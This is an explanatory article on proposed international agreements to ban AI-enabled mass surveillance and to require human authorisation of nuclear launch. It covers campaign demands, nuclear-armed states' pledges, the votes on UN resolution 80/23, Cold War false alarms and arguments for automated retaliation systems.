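# Proposed international agreements to ban AI mass surveillance and to require human authorisation of nuclear launch

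## What would the two agreements require, and who is asking for them?

Campaigners, United Nations (UN) officials and some governments want states to accept binding limits on two uses of artificial intelligence (AI). One proposed agreement would ban AI-enabled mass surveillance, which means using AI to collect or analyse data on large numbers of people without suspecting each of them individually. The other would require human authorisation of nuclear launch, so that only a person could order the use of a nuclear weapon. No worldwide treaty does either yet. The two proposals are often discussed together because campaigners put both on lists of "red lines", meaning things that nobody should do with AI under any circumstances, but they have less in common than a reader of those lists might assume.

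### What each rule would forbid and allow

A ban on AI-enabled mass surveillance would forbid a city's police from connecting every street camera to face recognition software and keeping a searchable record of where each passer-by has been. It would still allow them, with a judge's approval, to run the same software over one evening's footage from one railway station to find a robbery suspect. This second use is targeted surveillance because the police start with a person and a reason to look for them, whereas mass surveillance covers everybody before there is a reason to look for anyone. But software that looks for one face in a station has to scan all the others, so anyone drafting the rule would have to decide whether the scan itself counts, or only what the police keep and do afterwards.

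The nuclear rule would apply to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. The rule would forbid a system that classified a radar signal as incoming missiles and then sent the launch order to missile crews itself. It would allow software that compares radar and satellite data and warns the officers on duty, provided that a person then decides whether to launch. Such software is called decision support because it gathers or filters information or makes recommendations, but does not give the order.

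Human authorisation covers only the launch order. Some proposals go further and ask for human control, a broader and disputed idea under which people also govern the warning, advice and execution around that order. The concern is that a president who sees only what the software has selected may formally authorise a launch but have little real say in it. Officials and campaigners often use the two terms interchangeably.

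The usual shorthand for human control of a weapon is the "loop". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from a Washington research group, takes its definition from the US Department of Defense, which in 2012 described a human as in the loop when a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A human on the loop can stop the system, but it acts without waiting for them. In a fully automated system the human is out of the loop. If a leader is asleep, cut off or undecided, a nuclear system with a human in the loop does not launch, while one with a human on the loop launches unless somebody stops it in time. A rule of human authorisation would accept only systems with a human in the loop.

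### Four kinds of promise

Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that join it. A protocol is also binding and often attaches to an existing treaty, which lets the parties add a subject without renegotiating the rest. Campaigners also use "protocol" loosely for any agreed set of rules. A political declaration is a public commitment without legal force, such as the Blueprint for Action on military AI, which 63 states endorsed after a summit in Seoul in 2024.

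A UN General Assembly resolution on a matter like this records what a majority of states wants but does not oblige any state to act. Resolution 80/23 addresses the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the resolution as not legally binding and notes that every nuclear-weapon state voted against it or abstained.

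These distinctions matter because supporters of the calls below sometimes describe one kind of promise as if it were another.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the broadest of the three calls discussed here and the only one that touches on both uses. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) launched it with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. More than 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent people supported it at launch, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state or government, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Enrico Letta of Italy. By mid-2026 the campaign counted over 300 people and over 90 organisations as supporters.

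The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and they want the lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Their short text names dangers such as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations, but it does not mention nuclear launch or surveillance.

Both uses appear in the FAQ on the campaign's website, where the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* organisers give examples of possible lines. One would prohibit handing AI systems "nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions". Another would prohibit using AI for social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) and mass surveillance. The organisers add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line and that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views. The 300 eminent people who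 signed therefore support having red lines, but they can't be counted as supporters of either ban. They leave the choice of lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

The organisers also claim that each example already has international consensus, and both claims are overstated. They say the United States and China already agree on the nuclear principle, but in 2024 the two presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than "critical command-and-control decisions". They say all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture body, have adopted the surveillance line, but the text those states adopted is a recommendation, not a treaty.

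In the months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries with officials, company researchers and civil society groups. By their account, the same six areas came up each time: help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Neither mass surveillance nor nuclear launch is among them. (Help with building a nuclear weapon is a separate problem from who orders its launch.) The participants may have thought the two matters were settled, or too hard, but it is unclear from the organisers' account which.

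### The Dutch appeal of September 2025

The UN Security Council debated AI that same week, on 24 September 2025. In *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes*, a news report for the American outlet World, Russell (2025) wrote that the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, had urged UN members to sign a legally binding agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

Prime Minister Schoof's speech does not support this claim. In the United Nations transcript of the debate, he announces the final report of an independent commission that the Netherlands had launched and praises its "concrete recommendations", but he does not mention nuclear weapons or a treaty. In this debate the demand was the commission's, not his, though Dutch officials may have gone further on another occasion.

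The commission is the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, or GC REAIM. Its chair is Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, and its members include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) makes five core recommendations. The second is that states should agree, "at a legally binding level", that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control. This is the narrow rule, which covers only the authorising decision.

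Two sentences later the commissioners weaken it, writing that states should pursue these commitments "through either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A national policy declaration is ordinarily not binding, and the next government can rewrite it. Several nuclear-armed states have already made such declarations, so if a declaration is enough, they have little left to do. In their foreword, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers welcome the report as guidance but leave out the nuclear recommendation. UN disarmament officials took the stronger reading. In UNODA's *Responsible by Design*, an account of a discussion with the commission, the UN's High Representative for disarmament takes particular note of the call for a legally binding instrument.

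Russell also presents a speech by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as the American response to the recommendations. Kratsios did tell the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, but he was talking about global governance of AI in general, and the transcript shows that he spoke well before Schoof. His remark shows how Washington then regarded new international AI bodies. It is poor evidence about the nuclear rule, since American governments of both parties have said that a human will stay in the loop for the use of nuclear weapons.

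The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke in the same debate. According to the United Nations' press summary of the meeting, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he asked for a legally binding instrument by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that operate without human control. He also said that any decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans, but he did not ask for a treaty to require this. In November 2026 he repeated both points to the Council in much the same form, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

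### The Rome Declaration of July 2026

The plainest request for a nuclear treaty came from a meeting of Nobel laureates and others at the Vatican from 14 to 16 July 2026. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports more than 200 participants, including nuclear weapons researchers, religious leaders and staff of the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026) reports that more than 30 laureates gathered at Rome's City Hall to sign the declaration. *Humanity at the Threshold* (The Elders, 2026) lists two Nobel Peace Prize winners among the signatories, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege.

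The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) contains two nuclear demands. The first is human authorisation, meaning that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. The signatories also go further and call for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that people keep "meaningful human control".

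The word "reckless" implies that some integration is acceptable, but the signatories give no test for deciding which. It is unclear, for example, whether early-warning software that halves the time an officer needs to read a radar plot would count as reckless. A government could sign such a treaty and change nothing, on the ground that its own integration was careful. "Meaningful human control" has a similar weakness, and Russia has already objected that the phrase is undefined in international law. The first demand covers less but is much easier to turn into a rule.

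The signatories also want nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, and carry out "fail-safe reviews" of how far outsiders or AI could manipulate their forces. The signatories say nothing about mass surveillance.

### Is there a treaty text, and what became of the deadline?

All three documents are demands rather than draft treaties, which would set out definitions, duties, exceptions and a procedure for joining. The Red Lines organisers get as far as an outline, with a list of prohibitions, a means of verification and an independent oversight body. Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, wrote of the Rome document that governments and international organisations "must turn its principles into rules" (quoted by Clarke).

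In 2018 Joseph Cannataci, then the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, circulated a complete working draft of a legal instrument on government surveillance, though it was not specifically a ban on AI-enabled mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that there were no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear-armed states were not in active talks on putting the principle of human authorisation into practice. Someone may still have drafted a nuclear treaty privately.

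As of early December 2026, the Red Lines deadline is a few weeks away, and governments will almost certainly miss it. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. That would be an odd request if an agreement were close. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that in September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for states to agree on red lines.

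The signed text asks for a finished agreement with enforcement, but the organisers planned only to get negotiations started by the end of 2026. Under their timetable, governments would endorse a few initial lines at a summit in India in February. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a ministerial statement would launch them. A resolution late in the year could still meet this smaller goal. The campaign's attention has since moved to recursive self-improvement, which is AI building better AI. A year after the launch, CeSIA and The Future Society joined AI Safety Connect in urging limits on it in the latter's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

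### How the two rules differ

Mass surveillance mostly harms people who live under the government that carries it out. The harm is spread over many people and many days, and much of it is that people stop doing things like going to a meeting or phoning a journalist. A mistaken nuclear launch may never happen, but it would kill people in other countries first, including countries that have no nuclear weapons and no part in the conflict. Other governments therefore have a direct stake in the nuclear rule, while a state that signs the surveillance ban is largely promising to treat its own population better.

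The agreements differ just as much in how many parties they would have to cover. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in each a small group of leaders and officers handles launch orders. Almost any government can buy cameras, phone records and software to sort them, usually from companies, so a surveillance ban has to cover police forces, intelligence agencies and private suppliers. Suppliers can sometimes restrain a government, though no outside supplier has a comparable check on a president's launch order. According to the Red Lines organisers, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War.

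Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether launch orders come from a human or an automated system, and the few people who know the procedure may not talk about it. A breach of the nuclear rule could therefore go undetected until the missiles were launched. Surveillance leaves more traces, because cameras hang in public streets, agencies publish some of their contracts, and the people being watched can complain, sue or leak. But a camera that counts cars may also be tracking faces, and the processing that makes it mass surveillance happens on a server that outsiders cannot inspect.

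## What have nuclear-armed states already promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will control nuclear weapons or decide on their use, but none of them has accepted a treaty obligation to ensure this. In December 2025, none of the nine voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on human control, although several restated the principle when explaining why.

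In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". No state on the Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, has adopted that wording. Each has used its own, often in papers for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons outside the treaty.

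| State | Wording | Date and occasion | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" sovereign decisions on nuclear use | August 2022, joint paper for the NPT review conference | Political declaration |
| United States, United Kingdom, France, Pakistan | Nearly the same words as the joint paper of 2022 | September 2024, Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Political declaration |
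| United States, China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | November 2024, meeting of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Political declaration |
| United States | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions on nuclear use | Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Domestic statute stating a policy |
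| United States | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | May 2026, national report to the NPT review conference | Political declaration |
| United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | June 2022, Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy | National policy |
| France | Refers back to the joint commitment of August 2022 | 2026, national report to the NPT review conference | Political declaration |
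| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (machine translation) | 2026, national report to the NPT review conference | Political declaration |
| China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | November 2025, white paper on arms control | National policy |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | February 2026, statement to the Conference on Disarmament | Political declaration |
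| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Reply to the UN on resolution 79/239 of December 2024 | Political declaration |
| Israel | None found | | |
| North Korea | None found | | |

Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could not easily publish a rule about launching them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system, rather than promising human control. It does not make clear whether officers or machines would carry out the strike.

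### What each wording covers

Suppose that software classifies a satellite signal as a missile attack and drafts several responses, the president picks one, and other software sends the order to the missile crews. The US-China statement of 2024 requires a human only for the president's choice, because it covers only the decision to use the weapons. India's pledge is also about decisions. The American, British and French text of 2022 requires people to be involved in classifying the signal and passing on the order as well, since those actions inform and execute the decision. But it applies only to "critical" actions, and each government judges for itself which ones are critical. Britain's separate promise of "human political control" establishes who is in charge but doesn't specify how much of the work below that level a machine may do.

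China has accepted the narrow wording but, so far, not the broad one. At the Seoul summit it did not adopt the Blueprint for Action, which repeats the 2022 phrase about informing and executing decisions, the news outlet GZERO reported in *China's nuclear noncommitment*. (The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.) The White House had already disclosed that China refused to commit to keeping nuclear decisions with humans. Two months after Seoul, Xi affirmed with Biden that the decision should stay under human control. China may have accepted this text because it was shorter, or because it preferred to make such a promise directly to the United States. China's 2025 white paper goes further in one respect, since it covers "all relevant weapons systems", but the sentence does not mention nuclear weapons or define "relevant".

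The United States has kept its commitment to human control under a new president, with slightly different wording. Biden's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's May 2026 report also promises a human in the loop and adds "in all cases", but drops "all actions critical to". Read literally, the new text requires a person to be involved at some point in informing the president's decisions and at some point in executing them, but not at every critical step. The drafters may not have intended to change the policy, and the Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation.

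Section 1638 is the only item in the table with any force of law, and only inside the United States. Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise the principle, which is weaker than a prohibition, and a later Congress can repeal the section. It protects human action in carrying out the president's decisions, so it concerns the officers who execute an order and presupposes that the president has made the decision.

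Russia's position is the least clear. In December 2024 it told the UN that it considers human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and holds the human decision-maker responsible for any use of force. It also objected that "meaningful human control" is undefined, and made the same objection to other terms, including "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "predictability" and "reliability".

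Yet Russia's 2026 pledge that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" is no better defined. A leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system before an attack could say that human judgment had played the decisive role. Pakistan supports the phrase that Russia rejects, so the two could not agree to the same wording unless one of them changed its position.

### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

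Mexico led the drafting of the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. According to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta submitted the draft with Mexico. The adopted text gives the Assembly's reasons in nine preambular paragraphs and its requests in four operative ones.

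In the first three paragraphs of the preamble, the Assembly reaffirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them. It also recalls a 1978 document in which it asked states to consider proposals for preventing nuclear war, and adds that measures to reduce risk are urgent but no substitute for disarmament. In the fourth paragraph, it notes that states are building AI into many military systems.

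The Assembly is concerned that AI-driven decision-making could weaken human control, distort the setting in which leaders make decisions and shorten the time they have to make them. It is also concerned that AI systems can malfunction, be hacked or produce false outputs, any of which could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

In the seventh paragraph, the Assembly takes note of the US-China affirmation of 16 November 2024 and urges others to make similar declarations. In the eighth, it quotes the broader 2022 wording as the policy of France and the United Kingdom but omits the United States, which had agreed to the same wording. In the ninth, it acknowledges that AI could help verify nuclear disarmament.

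The central demand, in operative paragraph 1, is for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. This is broader than any pledge in the table, because even the 2022 text covers only critical actions.

In operative paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines stating that command systems using AI will remain subject to human control and oversight, and that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The second promise comes close to a rule of human authorisation. The Assembly also asks these states to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they carry out both promises, without prejudice to national security. If "nuclear-weapon States" has its NPT meaning here, the paragraph covers only five of the nine nuclear-armed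 states.

Operative paragraph 3 calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures (steps such as notifications or briefings that reassure other states without proving compliance). This work is to take place in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in 2026. Before the vote, Mexico stressed that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new process, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

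The First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Bjertén and Varella, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents, listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), included six nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS.

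### Why states that affirm the principle did not vote for it

Speaking for itself, Britain and the United States, France said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence, it repeated the three countries' 2022 commitment.

The complaint is accurate in that the only benefits in the text concern disarmament, but it is a weak reason to vote against the text. Australia made much the same complaint and voted in favour. Japan also spoke of balancing risks and opportunities, and abstained.

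The United States also objected to international control of AI in general, as Kratsios had told the Security Council that September. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it voted against a general resolution on military AI on the same ground, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. France and Britain did not oppose that resolution or abstain on it in the full Assembly, so they seem to object to the nuclear text in particular. A plausible reason is that operative paragraph 1 is so broad that it could cover routine communications equipment that has little to do with a launch decision, but the joint explanation does not mention this.

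Outside analysts infer from the votes that nuclear-armed states were wary of setting a precedent. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, argues that the major nuclear-armed states were avoiding future commitments that might constrain them.

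Russia gave the fullest reasons of any opponent. Its delegate argued that states should not discuss AI in nuclear systems separately from wider strategic stability, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main parties to any discussion. He also called the initiative premature because states share no definition of artificial intelligence or of human control. Without definitions, he said, any commitment would be "speculative" and open to different interpretations.

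Iran, which voted for the resolution, praised Mexico for underscoring the need for "meaningful human control", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The phrase does not appear in the resolution. Switzerland, which also voted in favour, said the text did not take into account what ensuring human control specifically involves in the nuclear field.

India abstained but affirmed the narrow principle that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons. Its delegate gave the committee three reasons for not supporting the text: the concepts needed more discussion, AI might improve nuclear command systems, and states should not stigmatise a whole technology. ORF analysts see little sign that India will move towards automation in its nuclear command systems in the short to medium term, partly because political leaders keep close control of the weapons.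 They nevertheless want India to upgrade those systems and avoid "doctrinal rigidity" as its rivals adopt AI.

RSIS reports that Pakistan objected partly because it wanted the resolution to address risks from AI beyond command and control systems. Pakistan also thought the drafters had overlooked how differently states manage those systems and disclose information about them. RSIS describes China's reasoning only as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. On 30 October 2025, explaining its vote on a different resolution, China objected to uniform standards of nuclear transparency and said that transparency measures should be voluntary and suit national conditions. China may have resisted a request to publish nuclear doctrine for the same reasons, even one that included the word "voluntarily".

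Israel and North Korea both explained their votes on other nuclear resolutions that day and did not mention this one.

Mexico made concessions to win these states over. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost a considerable part of its ambition, and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back".

### How much of this is agreement?

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons, ended a conference at the UN with an appeal to keep the weapons under human control because of the risks of AI. *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026), a report in the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo, notes that the nuclear powers did not attend, so the appeal adds no pledge from any of the nine nuclear-armed states.

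There is little sign of new agreement among the nuclear-armed states themselves. The Arms Control Association lists no US-China statement after November 2024, though its list would not include anything agreed since July 2026. It is unclear whether the 2026 agenda item has led to a second General Assembly resolution.

The Arms Control Association describes the pledges as "a broad but loose consensus", and both adjectives seem right. None of the seven states that have made statements on the issue claims a right to let a machine decide on nuclear use. Six use wording that covers a human decision or clearly assumes one, while Russia's "decisive role" falls just short of that. The United States and China made their statement jointly, which carries more weight than two separate statements would, because neither can later claim that the other meant something different by its own phrase.

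The states' promises use similar but not identical wording about the steps before and after a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France promise human involvement in warning and in carrying out the decision. Pakistan has endorsed the same language, but China and India have not.

Even the narrow principle does not clearly cover decisions made in advance. Suppose a leader orders in a crisis that missiles launch automatically if the capital is destroyed. A human has made the decision, but a machine then launches the missiles with no further human involvement. The American, British and French text of 2022 would rule this out, because it requires human involvement in executing the decision. The US-China statement could be read either way, so a treaty based on it would have to specify whether a decision made in advance counts.

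## Would a ban on automated launch make nuclear war less likely?

A ban would probably lower the risk a little, mainly by stopping governments from building a system that few seem to want today. How much it would help depends on which step of a launch a machine would otherwise take over, and on how well people have handled that step.

### From the first alert to the launch order

The American procedure is the best documented, largely because its failures became public. US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a run of false alarms and described the procedure in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then track the missile. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, so a fault in one should not appear in the other. Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that runs the warning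 centre in Colorado, compare the results with three other command posts in a conference call. If a threat looks possible, they bring in senior commanders, and if it persists, they bring in the president.

| Step | Approximate time | Who or what does it now | What a machine could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect a launch | About 1 minute | Sensors and computers | Already automatic |
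| Radars look for the missile, and officers judge whether the attack is real | 5 to 10 minutes | Sensors, computers and officers | The judgement |
| The president hears the options and decides | 3 to 10 minutes | The president, with advisers | The decision |
| The order reaches the crews, who launch | A few minutes | A chain of officers | Passing on the order and launching |

These times are rough. The figure for the second step comes from real alarms. In November 1979, NORAD needed eight minutes to rule out an attack. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memo by a White House military aide, a Soviet training launch in March 1980 briefly seemed to threaten Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and the senior commanders' call ended after five minutes. Published estimates of the time for the president's decision range from three minutes to just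 under ten.

Together, the steps take between 12 and 24 minutes. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, which leaves enough time, but a submarine-launched missile takes about 15 minutes or less, which may not. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), newer gliding weapons are not much faster than older missiles, but they cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes because they can manoeuvre around sensors until late in the flight.

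Of the four steps in the table, a rule of human authorisation would protect only the third, the president's decision.

### What people did about the false alarms

Most alarms never reach senior commanders. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conference calls between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four went up to senior commanders, and none reached the level that includes the president.

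On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The screens were at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, recounts that bomber crews went to their aircraft, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board. Officers contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Eight minutes after the data appeared, NORAD was confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

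The data came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. Hartinger (1980), the NORAD commander, reported after months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. Wright, however, repeats the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 was less convincing. At about 2.26 am, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles from submarines and then, soon afterwards, 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The defence secretary told President Carter in a memo, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), that the Pentagon's display later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. A faulty chip was putting twos in place of zeros in routine messages. All the command posts rejected the data within minutes, because the sensors had detected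 nothing, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and they differed from post to post. Technicians then installed an automatic check to catch a repeat. On 6 June the same fault got past it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

A less famous alarm, on 3 October 1979, is a stronger argument against automating the procedure. One West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In Odom (1979), *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, written that day, the same White House aide noted that the duty officer should technically have brought the defence secretary and other top officials into the call. The officers considered doing so but decided against it. Software that followed the written procedure would have added those officials to the call. That would still have been a long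 way from a launch, but the officers were right to use discretion that the procedure did not allow.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, took it for a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. A mistake was especially dangerous that year. A secret American review, described in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States may have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Nobody can know whether Soviet leaders would have retaliated if Petrov had reported the warning, or whether somebody above him would have had the same doubts.

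### What the alarms can and cannot prove

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged what the machines got wrong. That supports keeping people in the warning system, but it is weaker support for a rule that requires only human authorisation of launch. The duty officers, NORAD commanders and Petrov, who stopped these alarms, all worked at the second step, before the leader's decision. The rule would not require a state to keep any of them. It would preserve the leader's decision, a later safeguard that none of these alarms tested.

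Every false alarm on record ended harmlessly, which may make people look more reliable than they are. If there had been a one-in-ten chance of a human decision to launch at each of five serious false alarms, there would still have been a 59% chance (0.9^5) that all five ended without a launch. A record this short therefore can't rule out a dangerously high rate of human error.

The circumstances helped too. Wright notes that tensions were low in November 1979, a few weeks before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and that unrelated missile launches or a communications failure could have made things much more serious. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarises a similar criticism by the political scientist Scott Sagan. It also recounts a story from the memoirs of former defence secretary Robert Gates. In the story, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew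 Brzezinski, is told in the night that 2,200 missiles are coming. He is convinced that the United States must hit back, and is a minute from phoning the president when the alarm proves false. The story is doubtful. The Archive dates it to November 1979 and Kimball (2019) to June 1980. If it is true, a human adviser was ready to urge retaliation against an attack that did not exist.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 simulation for a real attack, since a realistic simulation contains everything that a real attack would produce. This is probably true of software that read the same feed as the officers' screens, but it is less clear for software with its own link to the radars, which detected nothing. The officers checked a second source in 1979, which took no special human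 insight, and an engineer could build that check into a machine. But an engineer can't list every check in advance, as the failed fix of June 1980 suggests.

There is also no way to tell from the alarms how often a cautious officer would make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever had to recognise one in time. People who favour automation worry most about this error.

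### The case for an automatic response

Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy expecting retaliation. If a first strike could kill the leaders and cut their communications, there might be nobody able to order the surviving missiles to launch, and an enemy might think the strike worth trying. An automatic response removes that temptation, because killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation. It could also make leaders more patient, since a president who is sure of retaliation has less reason to launch on a warning that may be false.

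In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system close to automated launch. Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, was meant for a crisis in which Soviet leaders feared losing control of their forces. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once somebody had activated it, Perimeter monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If it found none, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. According to the National Security Archive, a few people in the bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

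Accounts agree less about how much those people had to do and whether Perimeter still exists. In some, a loss of contact leads directly to a launch, without the officers. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described the system as improved and functioning. The Archive wrote more cautiously that Perimeter may have operated as late as the early 1990s and that only Russian declassification could clarify what happened after that.

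If the bunker officers did have to act, Perimeter would have satisfied a rule of human authorisation, because a person still ordered the launch. A state that fears losing its leaders can therefore get much of the protection of an automated system by delegating launch authority to people in advance. An officer with that authority might use it without good reason, but the ban would still take away less than supporters of automation suggest.

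The best-known argument for an automated American system is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), by two specialists who taught nuclear strategy for the US Air Force. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were leaving a president less time to respond, which might be six minutes at most. They considered four options. The first three were forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence of an attack, and weapons that would put Russia and China under the same time pressure. The fourth was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. They conceded that AI's failures were "numerous" and did not insist on the fourth option.

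Lowther and McGiffin took a firmer position five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). They propose that a new president meet advisers in peacetime, work through possible attacks and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only remind the president of the response chosen for that attack. In a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the adversary so. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on what the sensors showed, and the system would bring in a person if they disagreed.

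The American system in automatic mode would be riskier than Perimeter in one important way, because it would respond to incoming weapons that it had only detected. By most accounts, Perimeter waited for a nuclear explosion, and none of the false alarms of 1979, 1980 or 1983 involved one. Requiring several algorithms to agree sensibly protects against a flaw in any one of them, but it would not have helped in November 1979 if they had all received the same simulated attack data.

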